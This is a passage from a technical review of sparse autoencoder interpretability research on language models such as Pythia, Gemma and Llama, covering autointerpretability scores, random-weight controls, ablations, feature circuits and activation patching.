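ReLU makes the coefficients nonnegative and allows exact zeros. The bias b gives each feature its own threshold. The learned biases were always negative, so feature j is active only when the dot product of x and fⱼ exceeds −bⱼ. With bⱼ = −0.5, for example, a dot product of 0.4 gives a coefficient of zero, and a dot product of 1 gives 0.5. The threshold removes small false signals from overlapping features.

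The encoder and decoder share the matrix D because Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same, or nearly the same, as the direction that represents it. Sharing the matrix also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. It did not harm results on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP activations. Every feature has length 1, as the L1 penalty requires.

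When the encoder and decoder share a matrix, the encoder is the single shrinkage step that Denil described, except that training sets each threshold. The encoder therefore never subtracts what other active features already account for. An encoder with separate weights can correct for some overlaps, because its weight vectors can point away from features that often interfere.

### Scale, and the differences from Yun et al.

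Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on the Pile, a large public text collection, and saved the activation vectors from one layer at a time. They usually trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million vectors, passing through the data one to three times. A training run took less than an hour on one Nvidia A40 graphics card.

| | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
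| Model | BERT, 768 dimensions | Pythia-70M and 410M, 512 and 1,024 dimensions |
| Layers per dictionary | Every second layer together | One |
| Finding the coefficients | FISTA, 1,000 steps | One pass through the encoder |
| Features per dimension | Not stated | 0.5 to 8 |
| Training time | About two days | Under an hour |
| Evidence about features | Top examples, word labels, rewritten text | Automatic scores, ablation, activation patching |

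Both groups required nonnegative coefficients and used an L1 penalty. They also used similar amounts of data, since Yun and colleagues' 200,000 rounds of 200 vectors come to 40 million. The autoencoder was faster mainly because it replaced 1,000 inference steps with one, although the A40 is also a more powerful GPU than the one Yun and colleagues used.

Training a separate dictionary for each layer avoids assuming that a direction keeps its meaning throughout the network, but loses the direct comparison between layers that a shared dictionary allows. Unlike BERT features, Pythia features cannot depend on later words, because Pythia processes each word using only the text up to that point.

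### How the autointerpretability score works

Yun and colleagues had described about 25 factors by hand. To score many more features, Cunningham and colleagues adapted the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask for a description of what activates the feature.
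3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

Cunningham et al. used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because the method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and OpenAI's public service did not provide these for GPT-4. They skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

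A few errors can lower the score considerably. Suppose a feature is equally active on five of the 640 test tokens and inactive on the rest. If GPT-3.5 predicts activity on exactly those five, the score is 1. If it also predicts activity on five inactive tokens, the score is 0.70, and with 45 inactive tokens, or 7 percent of the text, it is 0.30.

These are the first five features of the dictionary for the residual stream at layer 1. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so they are a fairer sample than examples chosen for clarity.

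| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with low to moderate activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31. The description "actions" predicted activations slightly worse than chance. The highest-scoring description combines the number 5 with personal names, so a feature may be polysemantic even when its description predicts its activations well.

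### Comparison with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of several kinds of dictionary. Researchers usually score a sample because interpreting every feature is expensive. EleutherAI, a research group to which several of the team belonged, later estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionary features with the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and ICA. They replaced negative activations with zero for the coordinates and random directions. The sparse dictionaries had twice as many features as the residual stream had dimensions.

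The learned features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA's directions, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Language models were also poor at recognising patterns that depend on the previous or next token. These explanations are plausible, but the scores are also consistent with the method working less well in later layers.

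The paper's summary of this result calls the residual stream's coordinates "neurons". They are an easy baseline because the architecture gives them no special role. MLP neurons are a harder baseline, but many of the features the autoencoders found in the MLP still scored higher than the neurons.

ICA was the best of the alternatives. It searches for directions whose activations are far from normally distributed, as those of sparse features typically are. Across the learned features, the interpretability score correlated weakly (about 0.2) with how strongly the activations were skewed toward large positive values.

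### Controls for the score

Half of the test fragments contain some of a feature's highest activations, which could make prediction too easy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only random fragments. All the scores fell, but the learned features still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. This version probably underestimates the learned features, because one that is rarely active may barely activate in ten random fragments.

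Another possible bias comes from the threshold. A PCA direction is active on about half of all vectors, while a learned feature is active only on vectors that pass its threshold. To make the comparison fairer, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the K largest PCA or ICA activations for each vector, with K equal to the average number of active features in a sparse dictionary. This change removed only a small part of the difference in scores.

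Cunningham et al. also varied the size of the dictionary. When the dictionary had fewer features than the activations had dimensions, its features were about as interpretable as those from overcomplete dictionaries. Larger dictionaries explained more of the activations, which is a reason to prefer them. But if small dictionaries score as well as large ones, high scores are not evidence for superposition, even though the paper presents its method as a way to resolve it.

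### Dead features and lost information

The method worked less well on MLP activations, where it produced many dead features in all but the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, so the live features did not form an overcomplete dictionary. On the residual stream, by contrast, a dictionary could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some began to die.

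Many MLP features died even with no L1 penalty, so the penalty was not the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the MLP's nonlinear function, which leaves much of the space of possible vectors unused. A feature can then end up pointing where there are hardly any data and stop receiving updates. Separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive, and they planned to restart dead features from new values.

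The reconstructions also lost information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that always guessed evenly among 25 tokens would have a perplexity of 25. The rise means the model gave the right token 37.5 percent less probability on average (using the geometric mean). Some of the increase could come from L1 shrinkage, and some from directions missing from the dictionary. The interpretability scores don't measure what the reconstructions leave out, because they cover only the features in the dictionary. As one remedy, Cunningham and colleagues proposed training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector.

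### A smooth trade-off

In Conjecture's toy data, which had one correct decomposition, the reconstruction error stayed nearly constant as λ increased and then jumped. In Pythia, Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth curve instead. They call this some evidence that the activations have no single correct decomposition, but note that confirming it would take many more experiments.

The curve by itself is weak evidence against a single right dictionary. Even if one existed, its features would probably differ greatly in strength and frequency, so raising λ would remove them a few at a time and the error would rise smoothly. Paulo and Belrose's later comparisons of training runs are more direct evidence.

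### Scores from transformers that never learned anything

Cunningham and colleagues compared different directions within the same model. One can also apply the same method to a trained network and to one with random weights. If the autoencoders get similar scores on both, the scores cannot show that the method found something the trained network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made random versions by replacing every weight matrix with normally distributed numbers of the same mean and variance, except that one version kept the trained embeddings. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. As another control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so even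 two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

For each model and layer, they trained an autoencoder that kept the 32 largest coefficients, then sampled 100 of its features. They used a version of Llama 3.1 70B to generate a description of each feature. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether these were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

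In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random models had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near 0.5. Reconstruction quality measures were often similar too. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained model.

Random networks can produce interpretable features because the text has structure. Every occurrence of "file" starts from the same embedding, and random layers do not erase that information. Heap and colleagues show this for a single random matrix W. If the input is x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse, then Wx is (WD)z plus transformed noise, so the same sparse coefficients remain, along new directions. In their experiments, passing word vectors or token embeddings through a small random network even made them easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparse structure explains most of the result in transformers.

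Heap and colleagues found that the features of the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the activity became more widely spread in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more abstract. In the random models, features tended to remain active on one or a few tokens. "Active on the token 'file'" accurately describes such a feature, so its high score is correct, but the score does not measure whether training was needed to produce the feature.

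Heap and colleagues first published the work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the later version, they narrowed the title and wrote that they do not claim autoencoders fail to capture what trained transformers have learned.

### Replies to the random-transformer result

The result prompted comparisons with a brain-imaging study that had appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter replied that single-token features are the easiest to describe and predict. All three features of the random model shown in the appendix were single-token features. The commenter also pointed to a feature that tracks position in the text and argued that an autoencoder trained on a random transformer would not contain it.

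Bricken and colleagues had already tried the random-we
ights control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer. In the random version, they found many single-token features, such as one for "span", and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, which they could not sensibly describe. In that model, the automatic scores did separate the trained version from the random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

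These replies support sparse autoencoders more than they support using the average score to measure success. The criticism has limited force against Cunningham et al., because all the alternatives they compared came from the same trained model. Results from a random transformer cannot explain why the learned directions scored higher than PCA's, but they do raise doubts about what that advantage consists of. It was greatest in the early layers, where vectors are closest to the token embeddings, so much of it might come from features for single tokens. Scoring a random version of Pythia-70M with the same method would have tested this.

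### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover known features when the number of features is close to the dictionary sizes used for language models. Their data had 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with two in Conjecture's toy data. Each vector was a positive combination of 20 directions on average. They set the autoencoders' dictionary size and average number of active features to the correct values.

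The tests covered four modern designs. TopK is a k-sparse autoencoder, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of vectors. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions. BatchTopK matched only three with a cosine above 0.8, while TopK found 99.9 percent of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

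The test is harder than the paper's own language model experiments in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while a typical autoencoder in those experiments used one for every 14. Even when a random dictionary of this size is known, L1 minimisation typically recovers codes with only up to about 14 active features, and the average here was 20. This cannot fully explain why the other three designs failed, since TopK learned nearly all the directions when they were equally common. Their failure shows that a fairly good reconstruction can come from the wrong dictionary.

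### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders that could learn only in part and checked whether they scored worse. They trained them on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for 2,304 dimensions, and repeated the work on another layer and on Llama 3 8B. There were three handicapped versions:

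- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and feature directions learn.

GPT-4o-mini scored interpretability by describing 200 features of each version, then using each description to decide whether the feature was active in each of 100 texts. Half of the texts activated the feature, and guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90. The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the baselines, and its detailed results give 0.88 for the soft-frozen version.

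The study used three other measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Sparse probing selects the one feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features on average:

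| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, so current measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

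### How random the baselines are

The summary figures combine the best results of different baselines. The soft-frozen version matches full training on causal editing but not on probing. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

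The 0.02 or 0.03 difference in interpretability is probably real too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same Gemma autoencoder with five different random seeds and calculated from the spread that a difference of 0.016 between two single scores is large enough to be reliable. The threshold may be higher for Korznikov and colleagues' samples of 200 features. Although both scores are high, 0.87 also means 30 percent more wrong answers than 0.90.

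The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests, because training can still turn each feature a long way toward something in the data. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value r equals 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to r. If u is a real feature, the learned direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within the allowed range of any feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match but not partial alignment.

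They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. At that limit, a direction can have a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting value. This is better evidence for their conclusion than the result at 0.8, because the two measures of usefulness changed little even though the directions could move much less.

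When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature is active, which is all the interpretability score depends on. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for this score. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did much worse: only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. This supports the view that learning contributes a great deal to interpretability, though Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some random directions in BERT are easy to describe.

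Reconstruction depends more clearly on learned directions. The frozen decoder left 43 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 15 percent after full training. Studies of other kinds of data found the same pattern. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface, learned directions with 16 active features left 2.7 percent of the variance unexplained, while random ones left 22 percent. On the image model DINOv2, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that autoencoders with random directions had larger errors despite using more active features. However, the synthetic test showed that good reconstruction is not enough either.

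Some of the measures may be too easy. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. Autoencoders whose directions were closer to the true ones generally scored higher on sparse probing. However, when the classifier could use 16 features, nearly every autoencoder exceeded 99 percent accuracy on single features, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test the interpretability score this way, because synthetic vectors have no text to describe.

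### Scores and reproducibility

Another way to test the score is to check whether features that recur across training runs get better descriptions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

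The stable features had higher interpretability scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores as the unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of the descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy from their descriptions alone.

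Removing the stable features also affected GPT-2's predictions more than removing the unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. A feature's own score and description can therefore help indicate whether it recurs and matters to the model, even when average scores don't distinguish a trained transformer from a random one.

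## Cunningham et al. 2023: ablation and patching tests

A feature could have a perfect autointerpretability score even if its direction has no effect on Pythia's later layers, so Cunningham and colleagues also edited Pythia's residual stream and measured what changed. They removed single features to see which next tokens became less likely, and removed features in one layer to see which features in the next layer weakened. They also copied coefficients from one sentence into another to change the name the model predicted.

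### How much of a direction to remove

Because the autoencoder's biases are negative, there are two ways to remove a feature from an activation vector x. Suppose that feature f has length 1 and a bias of −1, and that f·x = 5. Its coefficient is then 5 − 1 = 4. Subtracting 4f from x reduces f·x to 1, where the feature switches off. Projecting out the direction subtracts 5f and reduces f·x to 0. Cunningham and colleagues used the first method, subtracting only enough to make the feature inactive.

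Neither option removes exactly the right amount when features overlap. Suppose x = 4.4f + 2g, where g is another feature with a bias of −1 and a cosine of 0.3 with f. The dot product f·x is again 5, with 4.4 coming from f and 0.6 from g.

| Edit | Amount of f left | f·x | Amount of g left | Coefficient of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 5 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Subtract 4f | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.12 |
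| Subtract 5f | −0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 |

Subtracting 4f leaves some of the feature in the vector, while the projection removes too much and leaves a negative amount. Both edits reduce the coefficient of g by more than half, although the amount of g in the vector is unchanged. A later layer that reads the stream along g also receives a weaker signal, so some of the change in the output may come from g, which the researcher did not mean to edit. If the cosine were −0.3, subtracting 4f would raise the dot product with g by 1.2, which could activate g if it had been inactive.

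The subtraction turns f off completely only because the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature. If an autoencoder used separate directions, the same subtraction could leave the feature partly active.

### The apostrophe feature

Cunningham and colleagues ran a short test text through the model and looked for the features most active on the text's last apostrophe, which follows the name "Dave". The most active feature responded mainly to a single, unusually large coordinate of the residual stream. The second was active on apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien" and "O'clock", and the third was feature 556.

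Feature 556 activates mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, and more weakly on some other punctuation. It does not activate on every apostrophe, and the dictionary has a separate feature for contexts such as "I'll" and another for contexts such as "don't". Pythia's activations do not depend on later tokens, so these features can distinguish apostrophes only by the text before them, which also determines what is likely to follow.

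Ablating feature 556 lowered the logit for "s" more than any other, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to predict the "s" in possessives and in words like "let's". About 12,000 logits fell, most by small amounts, and the published plot includes only decreases of more than 0.1.

The logit for "s" fell more than those for other tokens, which is informative because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Lowering every logit by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged, but lowering only the logit for "s" by 1 would divide the odds of "s" by e, or about 2.7.

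But after "Dave'" the model probably already gives "s" a high logit, and many changes to the vector might lower it. Cunningham and colleagues did not report the effect of subtracting a random direction of the same length, or another feature active on the same token. They also picked this feature by hand, so the result does not show how often ablating a feature has the effect one would expect from its description.

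### Ablations with matched controls

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran ablations of this kind on larger models and added controls. They first predicted each feature's effect from the model's weights. Multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits gives every token a score, and the feature should most promote the token with the highest score. They selected features whose ten top tokens were similar and whose scores were concentrated on few tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met these criteria.

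They then ablated up to 100 selected features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. As a control for each selected feature, they ablated one that had failed the selection but was active on the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length. The table gives the range of medians across the 16 layers.

| Measure | Selected features | Controls |
|---|---|---|
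| Change in the logit of the predicted token | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| KL divergence over all tokens | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The selected feature changed the logit more than its control in 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer. This comparison favours the selected features, because the measured token was the one the selected feature should promote, and nobody expected the control to affect it. The KL divergence is fairer because it covers every token. However, Liu and Deng tested each selected feature on the text that activated it most, and they matched the lengths of the directions but not the coefficients, so the control ablations may have removed much smaller amounts.

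Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, dealt with both problems. They required the control's average activation to be within a factor of two of the tested feature's, and they averaged the effect over every position where a feature was active in 4,096 passages. They studied features whose direction closely matches the embedding of a single token. In 178 of the 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, ablating these features lowered the logit of their own token significantly more than ablating the controls did.

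Part of this effect follows from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. Gemma models use the same matrix for token embeddings and logits, so any direction close to a token's embedding adds to that token's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore also used controls that were similarly aligned with embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine layers they tested this way.

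The effects were often small. Removing a feature for a number lowered its token's logit by 0.52 on average, but removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered it by only 0.06, and just 13 percent of the noun features changed it by more than 0.1. The two studies therefore support the direction of the apostrophe result, since removing a feature tied to one token usually makes that token less likely. However, the model seldom depends heavily on a single feature.

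Measuring only the final logits can also miss much of what a feature does. In Gemma-2-2B, with Google's GemmaScope autoencoders, ablating a feature lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, but ablations in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

Some features mainly affect attention. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and a token takes more information from earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect the queries or keys of the next layer. Removing these features changed attention more than removing controls in 93 to 100 percent of pairs for queries and 88 to 98 percent for keys. A test that measures only one token's logit, like the apostrophe test, could miss such an effect.

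How replaceable a feature seems also depends on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues read out a prediction directly from the ablated layer and checked whether the rank of the feature's token was no worse than about twice its rank before ablation. In the same model, Gemma-3-1B, this was true for 91 percent of the features from GemmaScope's autoencoders and 68 percent of those from another set.

### Tracing what activates a feature

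Ablation can also show which earlier features cause a given feature to be active. Cunningham and colleagues did this for feature 2027 in layer 5, the last layer of Pythia-70M. The feature is active on tokens inside parentheses, and its direction most strongly promotes forms of the closing parenthesis.

The researchers found the maximum activation M of feature 2027, the closing-parenthesis feature, in their data and sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between M/2 and M. For each feature in layer 4, they reran the model with that feature ablated and measured how much feature 2027's activation fell. They then repeated the procedure for the layer 4 features with the largest effects, and so on toward the first layer. This produced a tree of features with feature 2027 at the top. The researchers expected earlier layers to detect the situations that come before a closing parenthesis,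 such as dates, acronyms and phrases.

Many features in different layers of the tree represent similar things and point in similar directions. This makes the links harder to interpret, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the earlier contents in place. Suppose a feature in layer 4 has a coefficient of 4 and a cosine of 0.9 with feature 2027. Ablating it lowers the dot product with feature 2027 by 3.6 even if layer 5's attention and MLP do nothing. The link would then reflect a signal that persisted between layers rather than a new feature that layer 5 computed from simpler ones. One could distinguish these cases by holding the outputs of layer 5's attention and MLP at their original values during the ablation.

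Testing one feature at a time also gives misleading results when features interact. If either of two features is enough to activate a third, removing just one has no effect, and both will be missing from the tree. If the third activates only when both are active, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so the two individual effects add up to more than the combined effect. The six "an" neurons in Llama are an example of the first case.

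Cunningham and colleagues also tried to find links between features from the weights alone. They passed a layer 4 feature through the next MLP and compared the output with the features of layer 5, but found no meaningful connections. They suspect the method failed because a single feature is too unlike the MLP's normal inputs. Liu and Deng later made predictions from weights without passing features through an MLP.

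### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this kind of tracing and tested sets of features together. They also used Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features for each attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents".

Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the choice of verb. The features with the largest estimated effects form a circuit. The reconstruction errors can also be part of the circuit, since each autoencoder missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance.

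To test a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with average values and ran the model on new sentences. Its faithfulness is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m measures the preference for one verb form over the other, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3 with only the circuit and 0 with everything averaged, the faithfulness is 0.75. They also ran the reverse test, which averages the circuit and keeps everything else.

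Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the reverse test, replacing a few of the circuit's features with their average values eliminated the performance, while doing so with neurons required replacing hundreds. The features were therefore close to sufficient for the task and also necessary for it. This is stronger evidence than the parenthesis tree because it comes from testing features together, on sentences that were not used to choose them.

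The circuits still leave much unexplained. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, so the circuits partly depend on components of the activations that nobody has interpreted. To describe a circuit feature by feature, Marks and colleagues chose a small one, with 86 features and error terms, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

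Later work found that circuits of neurons can also be compact. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the outputs of attention, MLPs and the residual stream as "neurons". Arora and colleagues used activations inside the MLP, and found that about 200 of them in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for the same task. With the gradient method of Marks and colleagues, circuits of these neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of features. A different method of estimating the effects, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, removed the difference. Compact circuits are therefore not evidence that dictionary features are the only good units, although Llama 3.1 8B is more than 100 times larger than Pythia-70M and may differ in this respect.

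Marks and colleagues also tested whether people can predict the effect of an ablation. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is 50 percent if the classifier ignores gender.

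| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Selecting features by the researchers' judgements worked as well as selecting them with the balanced set's gender labels. This is stronger evidence for the features' descriptions than the apostrophe example, because the researchers had to make 67 judgements, and accuracy would have fallen if many had been wrong. They had looked at the tokens that each ablation affected as well as the texts that activated the feature, so the result does not show that the activating texts alone would have been enough.

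### Replacing one name with another

Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching to measure how many features a behaviour depends on. The behaviour they chose was indirect object identification, in which a model should complete a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They also used a target text, which replaces "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa". They edited the activations for the first text to make the model predict what it would predict for the target.

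The procedure first runs Pythia-410M on the target and saves the coefficients at every token. It then runs the model on the original text up to the chosen layer and replaces the activation vector at each token i with

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ (āᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ)fⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in the original text, āᵢⱼ is its coefficient in the target, and the sum covers only the features chosen for patching. The model then runs its remaining layers on the edited vectors. Patching a feature changes its coefficient at every token.

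The measure of success is the KL divergence from the target's predictions. If p and q are the probabilities that the edited run and the target run give to each token, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens. Suppose the model gives "Bob" 90 percent and "Vanessa" 10 percent for the original text, and the reverse for the target. The divergence is 1.76 before any edit. It falls to 0.51 if the edits bring both names to 50 percent, and to zero if they reproduce the target's predictions.

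To decide which features to patch first, the researchers used ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an algorithm for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. They treated each feature's contribution as independent and averaged the KL divergence over 50 examples. This produced an order in which each further patch usually reduced the divergence. They computed a separate order for each kind of dictionary, then plotted the divergence against the number of patched features and against the size of the edit.

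The main results come from layer 11 of the model's 24 layers, numbered from 0. The dictionaries learned from about seven million activation vectors. For the same KL divergence, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller edits than PCA. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from using an autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues also plotted results for layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23 but did not discuss them.

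Both the number and size of the edits matter because a large enough edit always succeeds. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the whole residual stream at every token of one layer exactly reproduces the target's predictions if the two texts have the same number of tokens. The experiment therefore tests how compactly each dictionary represents the difference between the two texts.

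A compact representation may be easy to achieve here, since the texts differ in only one word. If the dictionary has one feature for "Bob" and another for "Vanessa", reducing the first and increasing the second could account for much of the change, while PCA would spread each name over many components. The result is still an advantage for sparse dictionaries, but it might reflect features for single names more than features for the steps Pythia uses to identify who receives the snack. A description of the patched features would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not give one.

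The selection may also have favoured larger dictionaries, because an algorithm with more features to choose from has more chances to find useful ones. The comparison did not include MLP neurons or ICA, the alternative that had come closest to the sparse dictionaries on interpretability.

### Why patching every feature is not enough

Dictionaries trained with stronger penalties stopped improving at a higher KL divergence. The formula shows why. Write the original vector as x = Da + e and the target vector as x̄ = Dā + ē, where e and ē are the reconstruction errors. If we patch every feature, the edited vector is

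x + D(ā − a) = Dā + e = x̄ + (e − ē).

The edit therefore replaces everything the dictionary represents but keeps the error from the original text. If e contains information about "Bob", the model still receives it. A stronger penalty leaves larger errors, so there is more information the edit can't change. PCA with all its components has no reconstruction error, so it can reach a divergence of zero, though only after many edits.

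This limits what we can conclude from the small number of patches. A few features account for much of the difference that the dictionary can represent, but the rest may be spread over directions the dictionary doesn't capture. Perplexity rose when reconstructions replaced Pythia-70M's activations, which suggests that what a dictionary leaves out can matter a great deal to the model's predictions.

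### Sufficient changes, necessary features and unnatural vectors

If patching ten features changes the answer from "Bob" to "Vanessa", then changing those ten is sufficient, given everything else in the original run. The model might still have other ways to represent the name. Ablation would test whether the model needs the ten features by removing them and checking whether it still gives the right answer, but Cunningham and colleagues did not report that test for this task. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged does not prove that a feature is unused, since another feature can carry the same information.

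A successful patch can also create a vector unlike any that the model normally produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can give a false result. The patched direction combines a component that varies with the input but does not affect the output with one that affects the output but normally stays almost constant, so this pathway is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, (u, v), and the output depends only on v. The vector is (0, 0) in the original text and (2, 0) in the target text. Replacing the whole vector leaves the output the same, because v is zero in both texts. Patching only the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, changes the output. The difference between the texts, (2, 0), has a component of √2 along this direction, so the patched vector is (1, 1), and v is now 1, a value it has in neither text.

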